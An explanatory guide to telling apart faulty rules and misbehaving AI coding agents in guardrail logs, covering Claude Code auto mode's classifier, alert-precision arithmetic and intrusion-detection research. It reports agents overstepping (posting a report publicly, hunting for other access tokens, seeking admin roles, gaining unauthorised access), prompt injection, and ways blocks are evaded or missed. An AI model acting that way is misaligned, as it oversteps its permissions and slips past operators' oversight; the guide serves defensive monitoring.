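# How to tell whether a guardrail alert points to a bad rule or a misbehaving AI agent

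## What a guardrail log shows and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop and connects to tools. The model writes a request, known as a tool call, to do something such as run a command or fetch a web page. The program carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model uses to write its next request. A coding agent working on a software project may make hundreds of tool calls over a long task, including some that delete files, send data elsewhere or change a system that customers depend on.

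Few people want to approve those calls one at a time, so operators (the people or organisations that run an agent and are responsible for what it does) use guardrails. A guardrail is an automatic check outside the agent that allows, flags or blocks an action or output. When it fires, it adds an entry to a log. The firing and its log entry together are called a trigger, or alert.

A guardrail log often does not show why an alert fired. The log line looks much the same whether the agent tried something it should not have, the rule is bad, or the check mistook a harmless command for a dangerous one. An operator who guesses wrong might restrict the agent when the rule was at fault, which loses useful work and does not stop the alerts, or relax the rule when the agent was at fault, which may remove the only thing that stopped it.

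### One command through auto mode

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has unusually full public documentation of its guardrail. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the individual commands the program asks them about, which suggests that many of them click through by reflex. In auto mode, a second language model, called the classifier, reviews the commands instead.

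Anthropic's *Hooks reference* uses the command `rm -rf /tmp/build` as its example of a denied call. The command deletes the folder "build" and everything in it without asking for confirmation. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes how Claude Code decides whether to allow a call. Claude Code first checks the call against any fixed rules that the user or the organisation has written to allow, deny or ask about particular commands, and a match usually decides the outcome. It then approves read-only actions and most edits to files in the project's own folder. A deletion in `/tmp`, a scratch area that other programs share, is neither, so the call goes to the classifier.

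The classifier works from partial information by design. It receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls other than simple lookups, and the project's standing instructions. Before a command that could discard unsaved code changes, it also receives a report on whether any exist. It does not receive the agent's own prose or the results that tools returned. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent's prose could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and that text planted in a web page could do the same through a tool result. Leaving these out also removes evidence of where the agent got its information. If the agent cancels job abc123 and the user never named that job, the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up.

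The check runs in two passes. The first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. Only the calls it flags get a slower second pass with written reasoning.

The rules are written in ordinary prose, and Anthropic's configuration guide for auto mode ranks them in four tiers. Hard blocks come first, and nothing overrides them. The built-in hard block forbids sending sensitive data outside. Soft blocks come next and cover destructive acts such as a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history. Listed exceptions can lift a soft block, and so can the user, but only by describing the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, but "clean up the repo" does not. For the `/tmp/build` command, the relevant soft block is presumably the one against irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. A user who had typed "delete /tmp/build"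 should have lifted that block, but "tidy up afterwards" would not be specific enough.

When the classifier blocks a call, the agent gets a refusal in place of the tool's result. In most sessions the stated reason is just the name of the rule, such as "[Irreversible Local Destruction]". The refusal comes with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In an unattended run there may be nobody to ask, in which case the agent continues without the blocked action.

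The log entry records the session ID, the path to the session's transcript, the agent's working folder, the permission mode, the tool, the exact command, the agent's description of the command ("Clean build directory"), the call ID, and the reason for the alert. It doesn't record who created the build directory or what was in it.

### Four verdicts on one entry

An operator writes a policy describing what should not happen. Someone then turns the policy into rules that a machine can apply, written as code in a simple guardrail and as prose in auto mode. The policy and rules together make up the specification, which is everything that states what the agent may do. When the agent acts, the guardrail compares the action with the rules. Something can go wrong at several points: the written text may not match what the operator wanted, the wording itself may be faulty, the guardrail may mishandle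 a particular action, or the agent may misbehave. The `/tmp/build` entry lacks the facts needed to tell which of these produced it.

Suppose the agent had created the folder ten minutes earlier. The rule protects only files that existed before the session, so the block would be a **detector error**, meaning that the guardrail fired on an action the written rule permits. This could happen if a build script made the folder, because the evidence may be in a tool result, which the classifier never receives. Hand-written guardrails make cruder errors. A sample script that Anthropic publishes checks any command line with an `rm` step and denies the whole line if it contains the text `rm -rf` anywhere. It would block a line that removes one draft file and saves the agent's work with the note "stop using rm -rf". The general term for refusing or blocking an acceptable request that resembles a forbidden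 one is over-refusal.

Now suppose the folder was left over from yesterday, and any new build would recreate it. The rule as written forbids the deletion, but a fully informed operator would allow it, which makes this a **faulty rule**. Some faulty rules are deliberate. Auto mode, for example, blocks a forced deletion if its target is a variable that isn't defined in the part of the conversation the classifier receives, because the classifier can't identify what would be deleted. The block clears once the agent writes out the full path. "Faulty" is a harsh word for a tradeoff the designers knowingly accepted, but it fits for diagnosis because the check worked as written and the agent did nothing its operator would object to.

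Or suppose the folder existed before the session, but the agent's build has since replaced every file in it. The file names are older than the session but the contents are new, so it is unclear whether those files count as existing before the session. When competent readers with the full context disagree on whether the rule forbids the action, the verdict is **ambiguous policy**. It would be unfair to blame the agent or the classifier, since there is no correct answer until the operator picks one.

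Finally, suppose a colleague shared the machine and kept the only copy of some test results in that folder, which the agent mistook for scratch space. This is **unwanted behaviour**, meaning the agent did something a fully informed operator would not want, whatever the agent's reason. The definition does not depend on the rule, so behaviour can be unwanted even when every rule permits it, and then no alert appears.

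One log entry can point to both a bad rule and a misbehaving agent. Anthropic describes an internal incident in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt. If this happened at a firm whose policy was "do not share internal material outside the company unless the task requires it", the rule would be partly at fault, because two careful readers could disagree about whether a broken drive means the task requires a public copy. The agent would also have overreached, because almost any employee would have asked someone before posting the report in public. Tightening the wording wouldn't stop the agent from trying a public site when a private one fails, so the operator would also need to correct the agent. Correcting only the agent would leave the next one with the same loose rule.

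This mixture occurs in practice. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. A Korean summary of that document, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), reports Anthropic's view that some of the failures might not have happened if the tasks had clearly stated the target, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. Anthropic adds that ambiguous tasks come up every day in real use, so better wording is not enough on its own.

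Some log entries record a denial even though the guardrail never judged the action, so they can't show whether the rule or the agent was at fault. The logs of Cowork, another Anthropic agent product, can give the classifier's result as "allow", "block", "no_verdict" or "unavailable". Anthropic explains that the last two also end in a denial, because the check gave no usable answer or could not run or finish. Even "block" sometimes means that a check failed partway through. The gateway described in Redpanda's *Review Blocked Requests*, which sits between agents and the models they call, also rejects a request with an error message when it cannot complete the evaluation. A burst of such entries in one afternoon points to an outage. Operators should exclude all of them from their counts.

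### Why the agent did it

Anthropic names four possible causes of unwanted behaviour. The defence in each case is to block the action, so a guardrail can work without identifying the cause. The operator still needs to identify it, because a block stops one action without fixing what led to it.

*Overeagerness* means the agent understands the goal and is trying to help, but takes more initiative than the user would approve. One agent in Anthropic's incident log hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens it could use. The fix is to specify which credentials the agent may use for the task and when it should stop and ask.

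In an *honest mistake*, by contrast, the agent has the facts wrong. It believes that a shared branch of the code is its own, or that a live resource exists only for tests. Stern instructions do little here, because the agent already thought it was following them. It helps more to give the agent better information, such as ownership labels it can check, and to make test and live systems hard to confuse.

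The third cause Anthropic lists is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in a file, web page or tool output and the agent follows them instead of the user. The operator needs to find the planted text, close the route it came in by, and look for other sessions that read the same text. Rewording the policy won't fix the problem. The log gives little help with this. If an agent sends a file of passwords to an outside address because of instructions planted in a document, the classifier can block the transfer without having received the document, and the log entry may carry the same rule name as the entry for an overeager agent's badly chosen upload.

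The remaining cause is a *misaligned model*, one that pursues a goal of its own. In its description of auto mode, Anthropic wrote that it evaluates every model it releases for misalignment but did not currently see it in practice. The operator would have to take such a model out of service, tell its developer, and recheck earlier work that had looked fine, because editing the rules would not fix the model.

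Unwanted behaviour can also be classified by what the agent understood. In a *knowing violation*, the agent knew that the operator would object and went ahead anyway. Honest mistakes are never knowing violations. Overeager acts may or may not be, and neither is it certain for specification gaming, which is meeting the letter of an objective or rule in a way that defeats its purpose. In another of the incidents inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. The attempted command would be the same whether Claude misjudged what the role would grant or understood it and chose the role because it was quicker.

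### What an entry needs for diagnosis

Five pieces of information are the most useful for telling these possibilities apart. Claude Code's sample denial record contains some of them and points to others.

| Field | What it helps to settle | In the sample record |
|---|---|---|
| Rule version | Whether the rule forbade the action on that day | The rule's name, without text or version |
| Agent version | Whether a model update changed the behaviour | Absent |
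| Full transcript | What the user asked for and what the agent had read | A path to the file |
| State of the environment | What the action would have touched | The working folder only |
| What the agent did next | Whether it accepted the block or tried to get round it | Absent; the transcript has to supply it |

Rule versions are easy to neglect because the rules can change without anyone at the operator's company editing them. Anthropic's account of how it built auto mode lists pushing code directly to a project's main branch as blocked by default, but the current documentation lists it as allowed. An operator who judged an old block on such a push by today's rules would record a detector error, even though the classifier had correctly applied the rule in force at the time. Users who add their own rules and keep the built-in ones get these updates with each release.

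Claude Code deletes stored session transcripts after 30 days by default, so an operator who reviews alerts monthly or quarterly should copy the transcripts before then. Claude Code can also export a stream of events to a company's monitoring system, but at its default settings this stream can't replace the transcripts. According to Anthropic's monitoring documentation, it records whether each call was accepted or rejected and where the decision came from, but it leaves out the command unless an administrator turns on that setting, and it redacts the agent's replies by default. A rejected call also produces no result event.

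The state of the environment is the hardest thing to recover later, because a folder's contents or a branch's owner may have changed by the time anyone looks. Without a snapshot of that state, the operator also can't do a faithful counterfactual rerun, which repeats the incident many times with one feature changed to see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

The agent's next action after a block is easy to record and often informative. Suppose a guardrail blocks a deletion command because it contains an undefined variable. An agent that reissues the command with the full path has supplied the missing information. If it instead looks for a differently worded command with the same effect, it appears to be working around the block, and its operator will want to know.

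### What never reaches the log

A trigger log records only what the guardrail caught. The sample script that searches for `rm -rf` misses `rm -fr`, which does the same thing. In Anthropic's own tests, auto mode missed 17% of a small set of real overeager actions. Other violations never reach the check. A fixed rule that allows a command can let a destructive option through before the classifier runs, and Redpanda's guardrails don't evaluate requests that bypass its gateway and go straight to a model provider. If a user tells Claude "don't push", the classifier treats that as a reason to block pushes. But it rereads the conversation each time, so the limit can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space. After that, a push may not trigger an alert.

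A log can also omit blocks. Claude Code writes a denial record only when auto mode refuses a call, not when a fixed deny rule, a custom script or a person clicking "no" blocks it. An operator who collects only these records therefore undercounts the blocks.

Finding incidents that no guardrail caught requires searching the transcripts, and that search can miss some too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the first scan had missed, which Anthropic found only while gathering material for an outside evaluator. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity.

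### An invented month

Real logs with known answers are scarce, so an invented one has to carry the arithmetic. A software company runs three coding agents, A, B and C. In one month they make 100,000 tool calls, shared equally, so about 33,300 each. The company's guardrail enforces three rules:

- R1: no uploads to outside hosts.
- R2: no deleting what the agent did not create.
- R3: no changes to access settings.

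Over the month it blocks 600 calls, or 0.6% of the total.

That percentage doesn't measure the *base rate* (the share of all actions, blocked or not, that are unwanted), the *false-alarm rate* (the share of acceptable actions that the guardrail blocks) or the *precision* (the share of triggers that are unwanted behaviour). For example, precision is 5% if 30 of the 600 blocks stopped something the company did not want, and 95% if 570 did. The monthly totals would be the same in both cases.

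## Estimating how many alerts are real before reading them

A guardrail's precision follows from the base rate, the false-alarm rate and the *detection rate*, which is the share of unwanted actions that the guardrail blocks. An operator with rough values for all three can estimate, before reading any transcripts, how many of the month's 600 blocks were real, meaning they stopped something unwanted.

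### From error rates to precision

Suppose that 1 in every 1,000 of the software company's 100,000 calls is unwanted, which makes 100 unwanted calls and 99,900 acceptable ones. A guardrail that catches 83% of the unwanted calls blocks 83 of them. If it also blocks 0.4% of the acceptable calls, that adds about 400 false alerts. The log then holds about 483 alerts, 83 of them real, so the precision is about 17%.

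Bayes' rule does the same sum for any values. It turns the probability of a block given an unwanted action (the detection rate) into the probability of an unwanted action given a block (the precision). With *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate:

precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The top line is the share of all actions that are unwanted and blocked, and the bottom line is the share blocked for any reason.

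The 83% and 0.4% come from auto mode. Anthropic ran its classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, and it blocked 0.4% of the benign ones. In a separate set of 52 real overeager actions, the classifier missed 17% and so caught 83%. Those actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a loose remark from the user, such as "clean up the PR", as permission.

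This is what those two error rates imply for 100,000 actions at different base rates:

| Unwanted actions | Unwanted and blocked | Acceptable but blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 396 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 400 | 2% |

The guardrail is equally accurate in every row. Half its alerts are real when about 1 action in 210 is unwanted, and most are false when unwanted actions are rarer than that. The better an agent behaves, the less likely each alert is to be real.

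The same arithmetic explains why auto mode has a slower second pass. The quick first pass alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of the benign calls. If 1 call in 1,000 were an unwanted action, that would mean about 8,500 false blocks per 100,000 calls and a precision of 1%. Adding the second pass raises precision to 17% but lets through about ten more of every hundred unwanted actions.

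### Axelsson's base-rate argument

Security researchers faced the same problem with software that watches computer systems for break-ins. Axelsson (2000) applied Bayes' rule to it in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The paper starts with a medical test that is 99% accurate, for a disease that 1 person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, because there are so many healthy people that the 1% of them who test positive far outnumber those who are ill. Ignoring how rare the disease is when interpreting a positive result is called the *base-rate fallacy*.

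Axelsson imagined a site with a few dozen workstations that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each touching ten records, would account for 20 of those records. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 harmless records, 66% of its alerts would be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, that share would fall to 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rose to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alerts would be real, even with perfect detection.

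The false-alarm rate matters so much because it applies to nearly all activity on the site, while the detection rate applies only to the small fraction that is intrusions. Axelsson therefore argued that a false-alarm rate should be judged against the expected number of intrusions, since even a rate that seems tiny relative to total traffic can produce far more false alarms than there are intrusions. Auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4% is 400 times the rate that the imaginary site needed. With Axelsson's base rate, about 4 in 1,000 of its alerts would be real.

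That base rate was an assumption, and Axelsson said such probabilities are subjective until someone measures them. Coding agents may well overstep more often than intruders break in. The argument still applies wherever unwanted actions are much rarer than false alarms.

Low precision also affects the person reading the log. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff but cited studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false. If two-thirds of the alerts in a log are false, the person reading it may stop looking closely at the real ones.

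### How far to trust the published rates

A miss rate of 17% in 52 cases means about nine misses. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only overeager actions that somebody noticed, and those that nobody noticed might be harder for a classifier to recognise.

If 1 action in 1,000 is unwanted, a miss rate anywhere in that interval gives a precision between 15% and 19%. The false-alarm rate makes precision more uncertain, even though it was measured on a far larger sample. If all 10,000 calls were benign, 0.4% is 40 blocks, which is compatible with a true rate between about 0.29% and 0.54%. Across that range, precision varies from 22% down to 13%.

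There are newer figures for detection but not for false alarms. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a study in which a research vendor swapped one permission prompt in a coding session for a clearly dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 89%. The safety company Apollo Research also inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate on these fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, but Anthropic warned against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. A clearly dangerous command is probably easier to catch than an agent's plausible overreach, so 83% remains the more relevant detection rate, despite the small sample behind it.

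According to the same announcement, 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. This is not a base rate, because the flagged sessions were already the suspicious ones. The share among all sessions could be far lower.

### Running the calculation backwards

An operator rarely knows the base rate, but does know the block rate, which was 0.6% in the invented month. The block rate is the bottom line of Bayes' rule:

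block rate = *b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*

Solving for *b* gives:

base rate = (block rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator and use it to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. With auto mode's error rates, the estimate for the invented log is (0.6% − 0.4%) / (83% − 0.4%), or about 0.24% of actions, which is 242 unwanted actions in the month. The guardrail would have caught about 200 of them and missed about 40. The other 400 blocks would be false, so about a third of all blocks would be real.

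There is a quick way to check this. About 0.4% of 100,000 calls is 400 expected false alarms, and 600 minus 400 leaves 200. It also shows the weakness of the method, which subtracts one uncertain number from another of similar size. A small error in the false-alarm rate becomes a large error in what is left:

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Estimated unwanted actions | Of these, blocked | Share of blocks that are real |
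|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 363 | 301 | 50% |
| 0.4% | 242 | 201 | 33% |
| 0.5% | 121 | 101 | 17% |
| 0.6% | 0 | 0 | 0% |

If the false-alarm rate is 0.5% instead of 0.4%, the estimated number of unwanted actions halves. At 0.6% it falls to zero, and above that the formula gives a negative number. Sampling error in Anthropic's 10,000 calls alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 70 to about 370.

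Uncertainty about the detection rate mainly affects the estimate of how many unwanted actions the guardrail missed. About 20 got through in the month if the guardrail catches 91% of unwanted actions, and about 86 if it catches 70%. The estimate that 200 blocks were real hardly changes, since it depends almost entirely on the number of false alarms.

So this company can't use the backward calculation to determine whether most of its alerts are real. The calculation is more useful when the block rate is far from the false-alarm rate. If the guardrail had blocked 3,000 calls instead of 600, about 2,600 of those blocks would have been real on the same assumptions, and about 2,400 would have been real even with a false-alarm rate of 0.6%.

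### Why another site's rates do not transfer

The estimates above assumed that Anthropic's error rates hold at the invented company. OpenAI's figures for a similar guardrail show how badly wrong that assumption can be. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. When Codex asks to do something outside the sandbox, a second agent approves or denies the request. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the second agent, which denied seven.

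Seven denials in 10,000 actions is a block rate of 0.07%. Combined with auto mode's error rates, it gives an impossible estimate of minus 40 unwanted actions. Even if all seven denials were mistakes, the false-alarm rate would be about 0.07%, a sixth of auto mode's. Counting only the 720 reviewed actions raises the block rate to almost 1%, and the same formula then gives an estimate of plus five. The agent and guardrail are the same in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from which actions are counted.

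An operator who borrows a rate therefore has to know which calls or sessions it covers. Anthropic describes its 10,000 calls as real tool calls by employees, but doesn't say whether they include the file reads and project edits that skip the classifier. Rates per session are also easy to misread. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a denial, and takes this as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". But a guardrail that wrongly blocks 0.4% of calls at random will block at least one call in about 10% of 26-call sessions, even if the agent never misbehaves.

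Error rates also depend on how the examples were labeled. OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had already approved, which suggests that it wrongly denies 0.9%, assuming the users were right to approve them all. But in Anthropic's study with planted commands, the paid testers approved 86% of the dangerous ones, so some of OpenAI's apparent false alarms may have been correct refusals.

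The number of false alarms also depends on the work being done. A team that edits web pages gives a guardrail few chances to misfire, while a team that rebuilds servers all day gives it many. Axelsson had this worry about the largest test of intrusion detectors at the time, run for the US defence research agency DARPA. The test used simulated network traffic, and Axelsson suspected that the harmless background traffic was much the same in the training data and the final test. Detectors closely fitted to that traffic would then raise fewer false alarms in the test than on a new network. Axelsson couldn't check, because US export restrictions kept the data out of reach. For auto mode, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, built a separate test from deliberately ambiguous tasks. An average over ordinary traffic may be a poor guide to how auto mode handles such tasks.

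Trębacz and colleagues warn that the ratios in their snapshot depend on the use case, the environment and the sandbox settings. The invented company should therefore treat its estimate of 200 real blocks as a first guess and replace it once it has local data.

### What security analysts mean by a false positive

Even if the company correctly estimated that 400 of the 600 blocks were false, it would not know what to repair, because the false-alarm rate includes both detector errors and faulty rules. Security teams have had to separate these cases for years.

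Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people for *99% False Positives* (2022), all of whom work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems and investigate alerts. Fourteen agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives. The researchers then interviewed 21 practitioners from seven centres, five of them in the UK. One interviewee said that 99% of the centre's alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them".

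When the researchers asked what counted as a false positive, the analysts distinguished *false alarms*, which have no real security event behind them, from *benign triggers*, in which activity the organisation considers legitimate exactly matches the alert's condition. The standard example of a benign trigger was an alert for outdated, vulnerable versions of the Java programming platform. These alerts were accurate, but many companies knowingly keep old versions because some of their systems need them. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that the 99% consisted mostly of benign triggers and so did not measure how well the technology worked.

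In guardrail terms, a benign trigger comes from a faulty rule. The detector was set to report vulnerable versions of Java, and it found one. Even a perfect detector would fire every time, so the alerts stop only when someone changes the rule, for instance by exempting the machines that need the old version.

In another case from the interviews, a customer sold a product called a "drop table", which the analyst assumed was a folding table. Every sale set off an alarm for SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a website, because "drop table" is also the command that deletes a table in the database language SQL. The study discusses this case alongside benign triggers, but for a guardrail it would be a detector error. The rule was meant to catch injection attacks, no attack took place, and a detector that understood the context would not have raised the alarm.

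The same split applies to R2, the invented company's rule on deletions. If an agent deletes yesterday's build folder every morning, a guardrail that applies R2 perfectly will block it every morning. Retraining the classifier to allow those deletions would make it misapply the rule. A company whose builds leave no folders behind would have a lower false-alarm rate with the same guardrail, which is another reason not to borrow the figure.

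The interviews rest on a small sample that the researchers recruited through managers, and they report what analysts believe about their alerts. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, did the counting. They obtained 115 million alerts, raised between 2018 and 2022 by the network monitor of a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. They sorted by cause the 14.4 million that came after December 2020, when the centre had better rules and an automatic blocker in place:

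| Cause | Share of 14.4 million alerts |
|---|---|
| True attack (the attacker got in or did damage) | 0.01% |
| Attack attempt (the attacker failed) | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

Two of the centre's analysts helped the researchers identify benign triggers among the alert categories. They counted only clear cases, so 49% is a minimum. About 2.7 million of the benign alerts came from outside firms hired to test the centre's security, and 2.6 million were notices about failures in the logging system. Some causes had never been written down. The most persistent "attacker" in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the automatic blocker. A company that tests its own guardrail with forbidden commands will create the same kind of log entries, so it should label those sessions before counting alerts.

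A guardrail exists to stop attempts, so its precision should be compared with the share of alerts that were real attempts, including failed ones, rather than with the 0.01% figure. By that standard, at least 27% of the alerts were real, and up to 51% if every unknown alert was also hostile. The study's closest counterpart to a guardrail is the automatic blocker, which specialists ran and which acted only on patterns the centre considered reliable. Even so, 39% of the roughly 6.5 million alerts it handled were benign triggers, meaning activity that the centre had no wish to stop.

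Alerts and incidents need separate counts. In Yang and colleagues' sorted data, the 1,114 alerts from true attacks came from three attacks, and a single compromised database server accounted for 1,101 of them. Similarly, an agent that retries a forbidden upload twenty times produces twenty real alerts from one incident. The confidence intervals above treat each alert as independent, so they are too narrow when alerts come in bursts like this.

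### Sampling the blocked and the unblocked

The company can replace the borrowed rates by reading a random sample of its own actions. Blocks take the least work to check. If it reads 60 of the 600 blocks, chosen at random, and judges 20 to be real, its estimated precision is 33%, with a 95% interval from about 23% to 46%. That interval is narrower than the one from the backward calculation and doesn't depend on data from Anthropic's employees. The sample also gives the company its own false-alarm rate. If two-thirds of the 600 blocks are false, that is about 400 out of nearly 100,000 acceptable calls, or 0.4%. The sample has to be random because the first 60 entries, or the most alarming ones, would reflect a particular day or a particular rule.

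A sample of blocks contains no misses, however, and misses can be a large part of the problem. Yang and colleagues compared the alerts with the centre's investigations of 11 successful attacks and found that the network monitor had missed four. Account owners reported two of those, and other people or tools found the rest. Agent operators can similarly find misses through user complaints, restored backups and unexplained changes to shared systems. These sources reveal only the misses that somebody noticed, so the true number may be higher.

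Reviewers could instead read calls that the guardrail allowed. If the estimate of about 40 misses is right, roughly 1 in 2,400 of the 99,400 unblocked calls is a miss. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those calls at random would have about a two-in-three chance of finding no misses. Finding none wouldn't prove much either, because when a random sample of *n* cases contains no misses, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the 95% limit). For 1,000 calls, that limit is 3 in 1,000, or nearly 300 misses in the month.

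The review is more efficient if the company reads more of the calls where misses are most likely. Suppose 5,000 of the unblocked calls were uploads, deletions or changes to access settings. The company reads 1,000 of these and finds six that it would have wanted to stop. It read one in five, so it estimates 30 misses in the group, with a range of about 11 to 65. It should still read a few hundred of the other calls, because its list of risky kinds of call may be incomplete. Finding no misses in 500 of them would only rule out a rate above 0.6%, or more than 560 misses among all the other calls. The company may accept that much uncertainty if most of those calls only read files or made edits that are easy to undo.

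When a guardrail has two passes, a better place to look for misses is among the calls that the first pass flagged and the second cleared. In auto mode's tests, the first pass missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and the full pipeline missed 17%, so about three-fifths of the pipeline's misses had been flagged and then cleared. At the invented company, with 242 unwanted actions, about 25 misses would be among roughly 8,100 such calls, or 1 in 320. An operator who builds a guardrail this way should log those calls as well as the blocks. The other 16 or so misses would have passed both checks, so only the broader sample could find them.

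## Comparing alerts across rules, agents and tasks

The invented company could read its 600 blocks one at a time, but grouping them first would save work. Blocks that share a rule, an agent, a target or a kind of task often share a cause, so a single repair may stop them all.

### Finding the causes behind groups of alarms

Klaus Julisch, a researcher at IBM in Switzerland, took up this problem after one of the company's service divisions asked for help with intrusion detectors that set off thousands of alarms a day. In his 2001 paper *Mining Alarm Clusters to Improve Alarm Handling Efficiency*, he argued that staff should manage alarms by finding and removing their *root causes*. A root cause is whatever makes the alarms occur, which can be an attacker, a configuration error, or a harmless program whose traffic resembles an attack.

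One cause tends to produce many similar alarms, so groups of similar alarms are a good place to look for causes. *Method, computer program element and a system for processing alarms* (Dacier and Julisch, 2003) describes how to form these groups. Each alarm has attributes, such as its type, its time and the addresses involved. For most attributes, the analyst draws up a hierarchy from specific to general. For example, a timestamp can be generalized to Saturday, then to the weekend, then to "any day". Two alarms are similar if moving a few steps up these hierarchies gives them the same description.

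The ideal group contains at least a minimum number of alarms and has a common description that is as specific as possible. Julisch proved that finding it is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large log. The practical procedure is approximate. It picks an attribute, moves every alarm one step up that attribute's hierarchy, and repeats until a single description covers enough alarms. It first picks any attribute whose most common value covers too few alarms, because no group can reach the minimum size until that attribute becomes more general. Once every attribute's most common value covers enough alarms, it picks the attribute whose most common value covers the fewest.

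Suppose the invented company's log records the rule, agent and target of each block, and the company wants groups of at least 200 blocks. Almost every blocked upload has its own web address, so the procedure replaces each address with its host. Suppose 290 of the blocks under R1, the rule against uploads, then involve one host, a service that stores test reports. Those blocks are still split among three agents, so the procedure replaces the agents' names with "any agent". It can then stop, with one line that covers all 290 blocks: R1, any agent, the test-report host.

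To interpret such a line, an analyst checks which attributes are still specific and which have become "any". Here the host stayed specific and the agent did not, so the cause probably involves the host. Perhaps a shared test script uploads its results there after every run. If the company approves of that, these are benign triggers and the rule needs an exception. But the line could look the same if an attacker had planted an instruction in a file that all three agents read, so the analyst still has to open a few of the 290 entries.

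The procedure then runs again on the other 310 blocks. With a minimum of 100, it could produce the line "R2, agent C, any folder", covering 105 blocks. This time the line specifies an agent but not a folder, which suggests investigating C.

Grouping alarms can greatly reduce the work of investigating them. The version of the patent on Google Patents includes a month's log from a commercial intrusion detector with 156,380 alarms, and the 13 largest groups covered 95% of them. Someone still had to work out what caused each group, but they could investigate 13 descriptions instead of each alarm separately. Pietraszek (2006) built on this approach in *Alert Classification to Reduce False Positives in Intrusion Detection*, automating the handling of the groups and cutting the number of alerts by 63% on average. Al-Mamory and Zhang also built on it in *Intrusion detection alarms reduction using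 root cause analysis and clustering*. They traced false alarms to their root causes and found that most of those causes were not attacks.

The method misses attacks that set off only a few alarms, because they never reach the minimum group size. A single attempt to upload a file of passwords, for example, would be in neither of the company's groups. According to the patent, this is acceptable because removing the big causes leaves a shorter log in which attacks are easier to find, but that works only if somebody reads it.

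### The month's blocks by rule and agent

The invented company's 600 blocks divide like this:

| Rule | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: no uploads to outside hosts | 130 | 120 | 130 | 380 |
| R2: no deleting what the agent did not create | 15 | 20 | 105 | 140 |
| R3: no changes to access settings | 30 | 26 | 24 | 80 |
| Total | 175 | 166 | 259 | 600 |

C has about 50% more blocks than either A or B, and the whole excess comes from R2. On R1 and R3 together, C has 154 blocks, against 160 for A and 146 for B. An operator who compared only the totals might miss this and conclude that C is careless in general.

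On R1 the three counts are almost equal. If the agents were equally likely to trigger the rule, chance would produce differences at least this big about three times in four. The most likely explanation is something the agents have in common, such as the rule, the guardrail or the test script. The company's earlier random sample supports this. Based on that sample, an estimated 200 of the 600 blocks were real, and at most about 276. R1 accounts for 380 blocks, so at least about 100 of them must be false, even if every real block in the log came under R1.

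Agent C has 105 blocks on rule R2, six times the average of 17.5 for the other two agents. If the blocks are independent, the 95% interval for that ratio is about 4 to 9, so chance can't explain the difference. A bad rule alone can't explain it either, because all three agents work under the same rule and the same guardrail. C or its tasks must differ from the others in some way.

R3 looks like a smaller version of R1, but the company can't draw the same conclusion from it. With counts this low, A's true rate could be anywhere from three-quarters of C's to twice C's. The random sample doesn't help, since 80 blocks could all be real or all be false without contradicting the overall estimate. There is also no shared target like the test-report host. R3 may forbid routine changes that the company wants, or all three agents may be trying to get more access than they need. More months of data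 would narrow the range for each agent, but both explanations would produce even counts, so the company has to read the R3 entries.

### A model of the counts

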